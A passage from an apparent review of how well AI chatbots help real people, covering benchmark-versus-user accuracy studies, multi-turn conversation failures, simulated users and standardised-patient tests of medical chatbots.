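When the models worked alone, GPT-4o's free-text accuracy was on average 25 points higher than Llama's. The gap was 9 points among people who went straight to the chatbot, and 5 among those who tried the questions alone first. Chang and colleagues point out that a company might accept a loss of 5 points, but not 25, for a small model that runs on the user's own phone.

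The benchmark still ranked the two models correctly. People with GPT-4o did at least as well as people with Llama in every subject. Averaged over the five subjects, GPT-4o's users gained about 20 points and Llama's about 8, a larger proportional difference than the 9 points suggest.

With only two models, though, a coin toss would get the order right half the time. Comparing models of similar strength would be a harder test, and the researchers had planned something closer to that with a third model, GPT-4o mini. They dropped it because, in a pilot with 100 people, its users' accuracy did not differ significantly from that of GPT-4o's users. This let them collect more answers for the other two models, but it also meant they could not test whether the benchmark can distinguish between models closer in strength.

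HALIE compared four pre-ChatGPT models, three versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 and AI21 Labs' Jurassic-1. People who used the best GPT-3 version, which OpenAI had trained to follow instructions, answered 69% of the questions correctly. With the other three models, they got between 48% and 54% right. But in some subjects, the models ranked differently with users than alone. On nutrition, the smallest GPT-3 version had the lowest score alone but tied for the best results with users. On US foreign policy, Jurassic-1 scored lowest alone and the original GPT-3 scored highest, but people did better with Jurassic-1 than with the original GPT-3.

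Lee and colleagues take these reversals as evidence that a model's performance alone is an imperfect guide to how well people do with it. Their interpretation is reasonable, but each subject had only six questions, so one or two unusual questions could reverse a ranking. Lee and colleagues also scored the models with the letter-only method, which ChatBench later showed was the poorer predictor.

### Why high scores stop separating models

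A benchmark also becomes less useful for ranking models once they all score near the top, even if the relation between score and help stays the same. For example, if every 10 extra points on a benchmark add 2 points to users' gain, and other features of a model, such as whether it asks good questions, typically raise or lower the gain by 2 points, then those features can outweigh a lead of a few benchmark points.

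If the models' scores typically differ from their average by 15 points, the benchmark accounts for differences in gain of about 3 points. The correlation between score and gain is then 3/√(3² + 2²), or 0.83. If the scores typically differ by only 1 point, the benchmark accounts for differences of 0.2 points, and the correlation drops to 0.2/√(0.2² + 2²), or 0.10. Statisticians call this restriction of range. A study of five leading models that all score about 96% could find almost no correlation even if the benchmark can easily tell a strong model from a weak one.

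Chance makes the problem worse. On 400 questions, a model with a true accuracy of 96% could easily score from 94% to 98%, a range that might include all its competitors' scores.

In ChatBench, GPT-4o scored 97% on physics on its own, so a better model could raise that score by at most 3 points. People using GPT-4o got 84% right, so their score could rise by up to 16 points. A new model that explained physics more clearly could therefore help people considerably while hardly changing the benchmark score.

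### Experiments with many models

The best evidence on whether stronger models help more comes from studies that randomly assign each person one of many models. The economist Ali Merali has run two such studies, each with thirteen models. Merali measured a model's strength mainly by its training compute, the amount of calculation used to train it. More training compute tends to raise benchmark scores, but it is not a benchmark score.

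The first experiment, in *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (Merali, 2024), had 300 professional translators work from English into Spanish, Hindi or Arabic, either alone or with one of the models. Three experienced translators graded each text on a seven-point scale, and participants earned a bonus for good grades. With each tenfold increase in the model's training compute, participants finished 12.3% faster and their grades rose by 0.25 points. Each tenfold increase reduced the time taken by 21.1% for slower translators, compared with 4.9% for faster ones.

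These results are good evidence that improvements in models are not lost once people use them. Comparing people who used any model with people who used none would have hidden much of the effect. When pooled, the thirteen models raised the average grade by only 0.2 points, which was not statistically significant.

In the second experiment, from another paper titled *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, Merali (2025) gave more than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers tasks such as revising a financial report or analysing test results. The result for quality was less encouraging, but people with newer models worked faster, by about 8% for each year of progress, or about two minutes on a 25-minute task. A separate estimate put the gain in speed at about 6% for each tenfold increase in training compute, but it was too imprecise to rule out no effect.

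Merali also had the models do some of the analytical tasks alone, and experts graded the results on the same scale. The design is close to ChatBench's but includes many more models. The models' grades rose by about half a point with each tenfold increase in compute, and the best models averaged more than 6 out of 7. People working without AI averaged 3.5. People with AI averaged about 4.3 whichever model they had, which was better than the weakest models scored alone (3.3 to 3.7) but worse than the strongest.

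Merali concludes that people bring the best models' output down towards their own level. Pay does not easily explain this, since a grade of 5 or more doubled the fee and the best models' unedited work would often have earned that grade. But the participants may never have seen such work, because the models working alone received the whole task, while a consultant might have asked for help with one paragraph at a time. The flat line is also less certain than it looks. The study spread about 500 people over thirteen models, a control group and several tasks, so it could have missed a modest improvement.

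Results for programming are also mixed. *The RealHumanEval* (Mozannar, Chen and colleagues, 2024) tested seven models with 243 programmers, mostly students, and compared the results with the models' scores on HumanEval, a benchmark of short programming problems. The larger of two CodeLlama chat models scored 19% higher than the smaller one, and its users finished tasks 22.8% faster. GPT-3.5 scored 85% higher than the larger CodeLlama model, but its users were only 8.3% faster, a difference that could be due to chance. GPT-4o's users were not significantly faster than GPT-3.5's.

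Mozannar and colleagues suggest that beyond a certain point, higher benchmark scores may stop making models more useful in practice. Their data are compatible with this but can't establish it, because each condition had only about 25 to 35 people and the GPT-4o group took part later, after the others had been randomly assigned. No model significantly increased the number of tasks people completed in 35 minutes.

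Froma, Kouwenhoven and colleagues (2026), in *Seeking Information with RAG-Assistants*, found a similar levelling off with a different task. They asked 112 people nine questions about a flight manual of more than 400 pages. Everyone could read the manual and use a chatbot that searched it. The chatbot was built on a Llama model with 3, 8 or 70 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that store what a model has learned. People did significantly worse with the smallest model. The other two groups did not differ significantly, although the 70-billion-parameter model did better than the 8-billion one when it answered alone. The study had fewer than 40 people per model, so it could have missed a moderate advantage for the largest.

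Together, these experiments support using benchmarks to avoid weak models. They give much less reason to expect that a gap of a few points between two strong models will matter to users. None measured medical decisions, so they are indirect evidence at best for a hospital choosing a chatbot for patients.

### Why a stronger model may not help more

People's beliefs about an AI can cancel out its improvements. *The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration* (Qi and Wang, 2026) shows this with a mathematical model of a worker who has limited time and decides how much effort to put into each project. A better AI always increases what workers achieve if they judge it correctly, but those who overestimate it may cut their own effort by more than the improvement justifies and achieve less as a result.

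Suppose an AI is right 70% of the time, and its user checks everything and catches two-thirds of the errors. The final work is then right 90% of the time. A better AI is right 85% of the time, but its user trusts it and checks nothing, so the final work is right only 85% of the time. Qi and Wang did not test their model on people, so it shows only that such a reversal is possible, not how often it happens.

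Users also differ in how well they work with AI. *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (2026) describes a study by Riedl and Weidmann in which people's skill at solving problems with AI was statistically distinct from their skill at solving them alone. People who were better at understanding what others think and know did better with AI but not when working alone. The gain from a model may therefore depend on who takes part in the experiment. Vaccaro and colleagues found that people recruited through online work platforms gained less from AI than other participants did. HALIE, ChatBench and the Oxford experiment all recruited through such platforms, so their results may understate what other people would gain.

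## What conversation records show about where help is lost

The experiments show how little some people gain from a chatbot, but a score can't show what went wrong in the conversation. The participant may have left out a symptom, the model may have misread the description, or the participant may not have used a good suggestion. Researchers can check for each of these in the conversation records.

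### What users tell the model

Bean and colleagues read 30 randomly chosen conversations from the Oxford experiment, one for each combination of model and case. In 16 of them, the participant's first message gave only part of the information needed to identify the condition. Seven of those 16 participants mentioned more symptoms later, either because the model asked or on their own, and the other nine never did. Because the sample is small, the true share of incomplete first messages could plausibly be anywhere from 36% to 70%.

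*What's Up, Doc?* (2025), an analysis of real health conversations with chatbots, found that people asking about their own health may also leave out context without meaning to, and that they ask leading questions that invite the model to agree. Several Oxford participants asked closed questions such as "Could this be related to stress?", which narrow what the model is likely to discuss. A model could answer that question well without mentioning a possible bleed around the brain.

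Even people with a complete exam question in front of them often ask the model something else. Chang and colleagues used GPT-4o to classify the ChatBench conversations and found that only 34% mirrored the benchmark, meaning that the user's first real prompt was nearly the exact question, the model answered it, and the user submitted that answer. Leaving out part of a question can change what counts as a correct answer. For example, one question asks which of four numbers could not have been rounded to 500, and if the user leaves out the four numbers, it has infinitely many correct answers.

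Chang and colleagues then looked at more than 300 conversations in which the user ended up with the wrong answer to a question that GPT-4o had answered correctly in all 50 attempts on its own. GPT-4o gave the right answer in only 36% of these conversations, so in most of them the user never had a right answer to accept or reject. It gave no clear answer in 43% and a wrong answer in 21%.

In 69% of the same conversations, the user's first prompt was not a close copy of the question. Rewording may not have caused the errors, because people may also reword the question in many conversations that end well. Rewording sometimes helps. Chang and colleagues also examined conversations in which users correctly answered questions that the model almost never got right alone. In nearly half of them, the model had given the right answer. Overall, GPT-4o's users did worse than the model alone on 57% of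 questions and better on 15%. With the weaker Llama model, users did worse on 39% and better on 44%.

### What the model makes of it

Doctors ask questions when a patient's account is incomplete, but chatbots often answer without asking any. *Large language models provide unsafe answers to patient-posed medical questions* (2025) compared four chatbots and found that the most common fault was failing to take a history.

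Models also misjudge what users tell them. In two of the 30 Oxford conversations, the model focused on a single term, "pre-eclampsia" in one and "Saudi Arabia" in the other, that had little to do with the case. In two more, it began with correct suggestions but added wrong ones after the participant gave more details. One model gave a participant in Britain an incomplete US phone number to call and, in the same conversation, the Australian emergency number.

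In one example, two participants described the same brain bleed in very similar messages, but the model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room. Bean and colleagues treat this as a sign that models respond inconsistently to small differences in wording. However, StatsChat (2026), a New Zealand statistics blog, points out that one participant stressed how suddenly the headache began and the other left that out. A sudden onset is one of the main warning signs of a bleed, so the different advice was partly a reasonable response to different information. A doctor would probably have asked how the headache started. Here, the detail was missing because the participant didn't mention it and the model didn't ask.

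### Facts that arrive over several turns

A model may still fail when the user supplies every fact, if the facts come one at a time. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2025) tested this by splitting benchmark tasks over several messages. In one task, a boy makes 20 snowballs an hour, 2 melt every 15 minutes, and he wants 60. He gains 12 an hour, so he needs five hours. In the split version, a model may receive the 20 and the 60 before the melting rate. If it answers then, it will get three hours, and it will have to abandon that answer when the next message arrives.

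Laban and colleagues reworded task instructions as separate pieces and had a second language model play the user, revealing at most one piece per turn. Across 15 models and six kinds of task, including programming and mathematics, scores were on average 39% lower than when the models received the whole task at once. The models did almost as well as usual when all the pieces came in one message, so the rewording explains little of the drop. Most of the drop came from inconsistency. The models' best attempts at a task got only somewhat worse, but the gap between their good and bad attempts roughly doubled. The study found that models often guessed at missing facts, answered too early, and then relied on their own wrong answers.

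Newer models have improved only a little. The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy* reports that the same team found an average drop of 33% in later models, although some lost only 10–20% on Python programming tasks.

Real users may lose more or less than this. Laban and colleagues expect them to lose more, because the simulated user eventually reveals every fact and real people may not. *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (2026) notes that the simulated users never correct a model's wrong assumptions. Some real people do, so they may lose less. Bean and colleagues saw participants steer a conversation away from the model's mistakes. The 33% and 39% are therefore good evidence that the models have a weakness, but poor estimates of how much real users lose because of it.

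The same weakness appears in medical tests. *Benchmarking Multi-turn Medical Diagnosis* (2026) gave models each case piece by piece and asked for the diagnosis either at the start or at the end. Answering too early caused most of the loss, and asking at the end largely removed it. GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6 were much more likely to wait than other models. Patients can't easily save their question for the end, since they usually begin with it.

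Models do worse still when they have to gather the facts themselves. In *MedRoundsQA* (2026), Kimi-K2.5 correctly diagnosed 72% of cases from a complete record but only 42% when it had to ask for the information. It stopped asking too soon in 88% of cases. HuatuoGPT, a medical model, covered more than twice as much of the relevant information as Kimi but diagnosed fewer cases correctly (36%).

*Hx2Dx* (2026) found that every model tested was less accurate when it had to gather the evidence by conversation, though some lost more accuracy than others. GPT Luna 6 was the most accurate with the full case (84%), but GLM 5.3 Flash did best in conversation. A hospital that chose between the two by their full-case scores would have picked the one that was worse at interviewing patients.

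### What users take away

In the Oxford experiment, a relevant condition came up in 66% to 73% of conversations, depending on the model, but at most 34.5% of users named one in their final answer. So about half of the people who saw a relevant condition did not name it, or more if some of the correct answers came from people's own knowledge.

The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and 34.0% of these were correct. Of the conditions in users' final lists, 38.7% were correct. Picking from the suggestions at random would have been right about 34% of the time, so users' judgement added less than 5 percentage points. This is only a rough measure of how well users chose among the suggestions, because they may also have listed ideas of their own. But it suggests that when a chatbot offers several possibilities, most lay people are not good at picking the correct ones.

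How a model presents its advice may also affect what people choose. Cheng, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Rhetorical Misalignment in Decision-Making with Language Models*, asked 162 people with medical training to answer US licensing exam questions. The participants then read an analysis by one of eight models and could change their answers. Their accuracy rose from 45.7% to 57.5%, but on average across the models, 2.81% of responses changed from right to wrong.

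The participants then saw the correct answers and explained their changes. The most common pattern, in 58.9% of the explanations the researchers coded, was deferring to the AI as an expert. Others had focused on one vivid detail or possible harm. One participant gave up a correct answer because the AI warned that earwax might be causing undiagnosed hearing loss, even though the patient reported hearing well. In 19 cases, participants switched to a wrong answer even though the AI's answer was right.

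Cheng and colleagues call this rhetorical misalignment, meaning that the model presents information in a way that leads people to make worse decisions than the information would allow. The experiment makes this plausible but doesn't establish it. People who have just learned that they were wrong may invent a reason for their change of mind. The researchers also didn't isolate the effect of wording by showing participants the same facts in different words. They tried that only with language models as the decision-makers. The harm was also small compared with the benefit. After seeing GPT-5.1's analyses, participants changed from wrong to right in 25.6% of responses and from right to wrong in 2.4%.

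### How much is lost at each stage

Raman and colleagues used the Oxford data to estimate how much accuracy is lost at each stage. They started with the models' accuracy at naming a relevant condition from the doctors' full descriptions, then made the test more like real use one step at a time.

| Situation | Accuracy | Loss from the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| Model reads the doctors' description | 95% | |
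| Model reads a single message in the patient's own words | 83% | 12 points |
| Model talks with the user over several turns | 64% | 19 points |
| User gives a final answer | 34% | 30 points |

The "patients" here are the experiment's participants. The 64% is slightly below the 66% to 73% that Bean and colleagues counted, so the figures are probably accurate only to within several points.

The size of each loss also depends on the order of the steps. Suppose Raman and colleagues had first spread the doctors' descriptions over several turns, and accuracy had fallen from 95% to 85%. Switching to patients' wording would then have lowered it to 64%. With the same models and users, the wording would account for 21 points instead of 12, and the turns for 10 instead of 19. The order matters because a model may cope with a vague description or with facts that arrive slowly, but not with both.

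Raman and colleagues note that wording and turns together account for a loss of 31 points, whichever of the two comes first. That holds only if the user's decision comes last. If participants had instead first read the model's answer to the doctors' description, and 55% of them had then named a relevant condition, the user's decision would account for 40 points and wording and turns for 21. The finding that each side accounts for about half of the loss therefore depends partly on how the researchers ordered the steps. They present the numbers as an illustration from one experiment and a guide to what to test first.

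Whatever the exact size of each drop, a benchmark built from real patients' messages could reproduce much of the fall from 95% to 64%, but not the remaining 30-point drop, which depends on what people conclude after reading the replies.

Where help is lost varies by task. When ChatBench users working with GPT-4o answered incorrectly, only about a third had seen the right answer in the conversation, compared with roughly half of the Oxford participants who failed to name a relevant condition. ChatBench's four answer options probably made a right answer easier to recognise. The ChatBench figure also covers only questions that the model always got right on its own.

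### Reasons and causes

A transcript can show that someone ignored good advice but not why. They may have misread it, distrusted it or found it too frightening. When Bean and colleagues asked participants to justify their choices, two seemed to have treated the chatbot like a person, and one of them said it "seemed pretty confident". Another had apparently withheld some symptoms to check the model's suggestions against them later, which would look like forgetting to someone who read only the transcript.

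Sometimes people dismiss sound advice because it isn't what they expect from medicine. In *Designing Medical Chatbots where Accuracy and Acceptability are in Conflict* (2026), people in urban India read chatbot conversations and often took advice to rest as a refusal to treat the patient. One asked why anyone would take time off work to see a doctor who prescribed no tablet. A reviewer who saw only the transcript would mark the advice as sound and not know that the patient had dismissed it.

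Transcripts are also weak evidence of cause. If users who describe every symptom get better results, the full description may be the reason, or these users may be more careful or know more about medicine and would have done better anyway. Researchers can separate these explanations by changing the model's behaviour for a randomly chosen group of users and comparing their results with those of other users.

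### Changing how the model behaves

The remedy with the most evidence from real people is a chatbot that asks for missing facts. Researchers at Google built one for *Towards Better Health Conversations* and had 130 people discuss their own health questions with both it and ordinary Gemini, in random order. The new chatbot's first reply contained a specific question in 88% of conversations, compared with 8% for ordinary Gemini. People with questions about symptoms also had longer conversations with the new chatbot, about five turns instead of three.

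Participants rated the new chatbot as more helpful and better tailored to their situation, but had no clear preference about which chatbot to use next time. The study did not check whether either chatbot's answers were right. The new one also displayed its questions separately from its answer, so the layout may explain part of the difference in ratings.

Layout seems to affect whether users answer a chatbot's questions. In an earlier round of interviews, the chatbot scattered its questions through long replies, and only one of ten people answered them directly. One participant had taken them for "rhetorical questions". When another version spent the first few turns asking questions before it gave any answer, all ten participants responded. In Google's later study of Fitbit users, the chatbots that interviewed people named the right diagnosis more often than the one that let users lead. Together,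 these results are good evidence that questions can recover some of what users leave out, if users notice them.

Researchers have tested several other remedies only on models or in simulated conversations. Chen, Wu and Leskovec (2026), in *Found in Conversation*, trained small models to respond to facts spread across several messages as they would to the same facts in one message. The models recovered 92–100% of their single-message performance. *Intent Mismatch* recovered much of the loss by rewriting the user's input before the model answered it. Laban and colleagues suggest that users ask the model for a summary of the conversation so far and paste it into a new chat.

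*Multi-agent Self-triage System with Medical Flowcharts* (2025) describes a system that takes some of the decisions away from the model by guiding the conversation with 100 flowcharts from the American Medical Association. The system followed the flowcharts correctly in 99.1% of simulated steps, but that doesn't show that patients would answer its questions accurately or do what it recommended.

These remedies mostly address what the model learns about the case. The obvious fix for the loss at the end is to give people one clear recommendation instead of a list, but none of these studies tested that change by itself with real users. The German experiment comes closest, since people chose better after reading advice from the Ada app but not after reading advice from ChatGPT. However, the two tools differed in what they recommended as well as how they presented it.

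Giving users a single recommendation also makes the model's errors more harmful. If everyone in the Oxford experiment had followed the models' recommendations, about 44% would still have chosen the wrong care, perhaps with more confidence. Clearer advice is safest where the model is reliable, so developers would need to improve its choice of care before making its advice more persuasive.

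## Simulated users and patient actors as stand-ins

Researchers have tested many of the remedies for lost accuracy only in conversations where a second language model played the user. This is much cheaper than recruiting people, but the results apply to real users only if the model behaves as they do. Another stand-in is the trained actor, who is human but follows a script. Medicine was using such actors to teach and examine doctors long before chatbots existed.

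### How a simulated user works

A simulated user is a language model instructed to play the person asking for help. Chang and colleagues built one with GPT-4o for their ChatBench study. They gave the simulator an exam question with four answer options and told it that it was a human user trying to answer the question with an AI system. The simulator wrote an opening message, and the chatbot under test saw only that message and replied. After each reply, the simulator received the conversation so far and either gave its final answer as a letter or wrote another message. Chang and colleagues ran ten such conversations per question and counted the right answers to estimate assisted accuracy without human users.

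A medical version replaces the exam question with a written case and asks the simulated patient at the end to name a condition and the level of care needed. Bean and colleagues tried this with the ten cases from the Oxford experiment. Their simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, compared with at most 34.5% for the real participants.

When Bean and colleagues compared the Oxford results for simulated patients and real people case by case, the slopes were near zero, meaning that people did hardly any better on the cases where simulated patients did well. Researchers therefore can't just subtract 26 points from the simulated patients' scores to learn which cases cause people trouble.

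The simulated patients also behaved too much alike. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and case, either every simulated patient chose the right care or none did. Real people with the same case and the same chatbot make different choices. More runs would not fix this, because a thousand simulated patients who all decide the same way provide little more information than one. The test covered only ten cases and three models from 2024, but it is the most direct evidence on medical advice. It counts heavily against using such a simulator to find out where a chatbot is dangerous.

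### Replacing simulated customers with people

The largest check of this kind used τ-bench, a customer service benchmark. In τ-bench, a simulated customer makes a request, such as a flight change or a refund. An AI agent, a model that can look up and edit the company's records, handles the request, and a program checks whether the final records are right. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) kept the same agent and the same 165 tasks but had 451 people play the customer. Three separate groups covered all the tasks, which let the team measure how closely one group of people resembles another. They also compared 31 simulators with the people.

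They summarise the resemblance in an index from 0 to 100, which is the average of six scores. Four of these compare behaviour: style of writing, how much information customers give at a time, how they handle uncertainty, and how they react when things go wrong. For each habit, the researchers compare how often it occurs in the two groups:

score = 100 × 2 × (the lower rate) / (the sum of both rates)

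A score of 100 means the simulator and people behaved a given way at the same rate. When GPT-4o played the customer, 49.0% of its messages were polite, compared with 15.3% of people's, for a score of about 48. For short messages, the rates were 1.0% and 29.0%, for a score of about 7. The fifth score measures how closely the agent's success rate with the simulator matches its success rate with people on tasks of similar difficulty. The sixth compares the ratings that simulators and people gave the agent afterwards.

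The best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0 on the overall index, while groups of people compared with each other scored 92.7. About two-thirds of that gap comes from DeepSeek's writing style and its ratings, and only about 4% from the agent's success rate. Someone who just wants to know how often an agent succeeds could therefore reasonably ignore much of the index. On success rates alone, GPT-4o was the closest of the main simulators, with an average error of 9.6 percentage points, against 8.1 between groups of people, although its overall index was only 71.2. However, GPT-4o's lead was identified only after the results were in, so it would need to be tested on new tasks.

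Most of the general-purpose simulators also inflated the agent's success rate, which was 63.6% with people and up to 77.8% with simulators. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to simulators being too cooperative. A simulated customer tends to give a full name, email address and order number at once, while a real one might give only a first name and mention a return. Simulators also rarely get angry when the agent makes a mistake. This explanation is plausible, but the study did not vary these habits one at a time to see which raised the success rate. In medicine, giving all the details at the start would be the most misleading habit, since many Oxford participants began with an incomplete description.

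The success rate is a doubtful criterion here. People judged 70.6% of the conversations that the program had marked as failures to be successes, and a third of those it had marked as successes to be failures or only partly successful. A simulator could match the program's score perfectly and still mislead a company about whether its customers got what they wanted.

Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, ran a similar check with people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. When they first varied only the model that played the customer, the same agent's success rate on 115 retail tasks ranged from 67.0% to 75.9%. A developer could therefore raise an agent's score by about 9 points by changing the simulated customer, without improving the agent.

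The comparison with people used 18 tasks, three at each of six levels of difficulty, ranging from tasks where the agent had failed in all five simulated runs to tasks where it had succeeded in all five. Its average success rate in simulation was therefore 50% by design. With American participants it was 45.2%, but the two averages are close partly because errors in opposite directions offset each other. On the tasks where the agent had always failed with the simulator, it succeeded with 30.8% of people. On those where it had succeeded in 60% of simulated runs, it succeeded with 39.0% of people.

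How the researchers selected the tasks probably explains some of the first error. An agent that succeeds 20% of the time has about a one-in-three chance of failing five attempts in a row, so some of the "impossible" tasks would have gone better in a second round with the same simulator. Task selection can't easily explain the drop from 60% to 39%, though three tasks are very few to judge by.

The simulator was also a less accurate stand-in for some people than for others. Its average error was 11.7 points for white speakers of Standard American English and 20.3 points for Black speakers of African American Vernacular English. The agent succeeded 50.6% of the time with the first group and 39.4% of the time with the second. A company that tested only in simulation would not have found this gap.

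Simulation can also lead developers to fix the wrong problems. Seshadri and colleagues read 45 failed conversations with people and 45 with simulators. They attributed the failure mainly to the user in 62.2% of the conversations with people but only 40.0% of those with simulators. Developers who saw only the simulated failures would probably work on the agent's mistakes and neglect the misunderstandings that cause more trouble in practice.

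### Making simulators behave more like people

Zhou and colleagues gave the simulator a prompt describing how people behave, based on their own findings, and tested it on 50 tasks. Some of the simulator's habits became more human, but its index fell from 70.9 to 64.6, and its average error on the agent's success rate grew from 18 to 29 points. This suggests that correcting one habit can make others worse, though one small trial doesn't rule out that better instructions could work.

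A larger model is not a reliable fix either. *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (Mehri, Laban and colleagues, 2026) tested 24 simulators by giving them the goals of real users from 5,000 coding and 5,000 writing conversations. A language model described how each real or simulated user behaved, and a program sorted similar descriptions into 500 groups. The researchers then compared how real and simulated users were distributed across the groups, using a measure that is 0 when the two distributions are identical.

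On coding, two sets of real users differed by 0.028, while the closest simulator, Gemini 3.1 Pro, differed from real users by 0.246. On writing, two sets of real users differed by 0.020, while the closest simulator, UserLM-8b, a small model trained on real users' messages, differed from them by 0.411. That figure may understate the difference, because UserLM-8b's training data overlapped with the test. Larger models were closer to real users in only some model families. Combining simulators that behave differently brought the results closer to those of real users, which would make sense if each simulator imitates a different part of the public.

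*Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural* (2026) found that ordinary assistants playing a user mention more of what the task requires but sound artificial, while most models trained on real users' messages sound natural but leave more out. The paper's own simulator, UserLM-2.0, is the best so far at combining the two, but real conversations still lead it by 28.2% on naturalness and 8.0% on coverage of the task's requirements. A hundred usable conversations cost $0.11 with UserLM-2.0, compared with $205.20 when GPT-5.6-Sol plays the user.

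### Evidence that training on real conversations works

Chang and colleagues make the strongest case that a simulator can learn to predict people's results. They fine-tuned GPT-4o (trained it further) on the ChatBench conversations about 237 questions and tested it on the other 159. The model learned to produce each message the user had written and then the answer the user had chosen, even when it was wrong. The table shows how well each method's estimates correlated with people's accuracy on the test questions that at least five people had answered.

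| Source of the estimate | People using GPT-4o | People using Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone, letter only | 0.30 | 0.21 |
| Model alone, free text | 0.49 | 0.61 |
| Simulator before fine-tuning | 0.41 | 0.39 |
| Simulator after fine-tuning | 0.63 | 0.65 |

Fine-tuning the simulator on real conversations raised the correlations by 22 and 26 points. The original simulator rarely made the mistakes people make, so it greatly overestimated how well they would do. Fine-tuning corrected much of this overestimate.

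The improvement looks smaller compared with the second row, where the chatbot is asked the question directly and answers in its own words. Before fine-tuning, the simulator predicted people's results less well than this method. After fine-tuning, it was clearly better for GPT-4o, but for Llama its lead was only 0.04, which could easily be due to chance. A developer without thousands of real conversations to train on would have predicted people's results better by asking the chatbot directly.

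The test and training questions also came from the same five subjects, and workers from the same online pool had discussed both sets with the same two chatbots. Good predictions on the test questions are evidence that the simulator can fill gaps in an existing study, but much weaker evidence that it could predict how patients would use a new medical chatbot.

Another test is whether an assistant trained with simulated users gets better with real ones. In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) trained copies of a small assistant with different simulators, using scores that other language models gave the conversations. With a simulator that was only told to play a user, the assistant's average score rose from 68.5 to 88.5 out of 100. But when people compared it with the untrained assistant on writing tasks, they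 preferred the trained one 50.6% of the time.

The study's 283 participants preferred drafts from the assistant trained with a simulator fine-tuned on real conversations over the untrained assistant's drafts 58.1% of the time. In automated tests, a larger fine-tuned simulator produced a better assistant, but a larger role-playing one did not. The study measured only which drafts people liked, not whether either assistant would help anyone reach a correct decision. It is still good evidence that the source of a simulator's behaviour matters to real users.

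### Whether a simulator works on a new task

Developers mostly want simulators for products that nobody has tried yet, so a simulator's accuracy on unfamiliar tasks matters more than its accuracy on held-out questions from the same study. The evidence on this is thin and mixed. HumanLM-opinion, a small model trained to imitate people, resembled real users almost as closely as Gemini 3.1 Pro did in the coding conversations that Mehri and colleagues analysed. But it scored only 46.9 on the customer-service index, well below ordinary models without such training. The two studies measure resemblance differently, but a model that imitates programmers closely evidently may not imitate airline passengers convincingly.

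The most encouraging result comes from *OdysSim* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026), by much of the same team that built the index. They trained a small open model on 21.4 million interactions from 62 public sources, then tested it as a simulated customer on τ-bench customer service tasks, which were not part of its training. It scored 93.2 for how customers react, almost the same as people's 93.5. This is only one of the index's six scores, and it is based on counts of words and phrases across all messages, whether or not the agent had just made a mistake. The result supports the claim that some learned behaviour carries over to a new task, but it doesn't show whether the agent succeeds as often with the model as with people, which a developer would need to know.

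Most checks on medical simulators have been less demanding. *VeriSim* (2026) made simulated patients communicate poorly and found that medical models' accuracy fell by about 15 to 22 points. Experts rated the conversations 4.05 out of 5 for realism. *Do LLMs Triage Like Clinicians?* (2025) chose its simulator by comparing several with three physicians who played patients. Physicians know which symptoms matter, so a simulator that resembles them may well mention those symptoms more readily than real patients would, which is the fault that most needs removing. *Automatic Interactive Evaluation for Large Language Models with State Aware Patient Simulator* (2024) also compared its simulator with people acting as patients. *PSI-Bench* (2026) compared simulations of patients with depression against human patients and found differences in behaviour that earlier checks had largely missed.

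These results support using simulators to find faults. If a chatbot forgets what a simulated patient said two messages earlier, it will probably do the same with a real one, and the developer can fix the problem without recruiting anyone. A good score in simulation is much weaker evidence of how a chatbot will do with real users, because simulated users tend to be easier to work with. Zhou and colleagues recommend comparing many agents in simulation and then having people repeat a smaller set of tasks.

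### Standardised patients and ERNIE Bot

A standardised patient is a person trained to present a scripted case the same way every time. In *Quality, Safety, and Disparities of AI Chatbots in Managing Chronic Diseases*, Si, Meng and colleagues (2025) used two standardised patients to test ERNIE Bot, a popular chatbot from the Chinese company Baidu. The two presented either asthma or unstable angina, a type of chest pain that can precede a heart attack. They opened with the main complaint and answered the chatbot's questions from a script that senior doctors had checked.

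The script also let the researchers vary six patient traits, including age, sex, household wealth and health insurance. With two options for each trait, they created 64 different patients. Each patient presented each disease three times, for 384 trials. ERNIE Bot prescribed an average of 4.45 medications to richer patients and 3.73 to poorer ones with the same symptoms. Real patients could not have provided such clear evidence, because rich and poor patients also differ in their illnesses and in how they describe them.

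ERNIE Bot asked only 20.3% of the questions that the guidelines treat as essential, but 77.3% of its consultations included the correct diagnosis and 94.3% included a suitable drug. As in the Oxford experiment, the scoring rule favoured long lists. Only 55.5% of the first diagnoses were right, and 91.9% of the consultations included an unnecessary test. An inappropriate drug appeared in 57.8%, and a list that included a suitable drug would be of little use to a patient who had to guess which of four drugs to take.

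*Patient-Facing AI Chatbots vs Primary Care Physicians* describes a larger comparison that used the same two diseases. Standardised patients consulted two newer chatbots and primary care doctors in Henan province. The table shows how often each made the correct diagnosis.

| | Any diagnosis correct | First diagnosis correct | First correct, angina | First correct, asthma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Primary care doctors | 30.6% | 30.6% | 56.5% | 4.8% |
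| ChatGPT-4o | 94.0% | 76.2% | 80.6% | 71.8% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 99.2% | 87.5% | 78.2% | 96.8% |

The chatbots did far better than the doctors even when only the first diagnosis counted. The doctors do not seem to have been unusually weak, since a nationwide sample had diagnosed only 19.3% of such cases correctly. But the asthma result may be unfair to them, because a doctor can listen to the patient's chest, and a healthy actor's lungs don't wheeze. A chatbot has only the script, which describes the squeaking sound, the attacks in cold air and the symptoms getting worse at night.

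The chatbots again prescribed too much. In one analysis, ChatGPT-4o was about 47 percentage points more likely than the doctors to include an inappropriate drug, and DeepSeek R1 was about 39 points more likely. Judging the two chatbots only by their diagnoses would miss this risk. It matters more for people who buy their own medicine than for those whose doctor checks the list of drugs.

### Google's studies with patient actors

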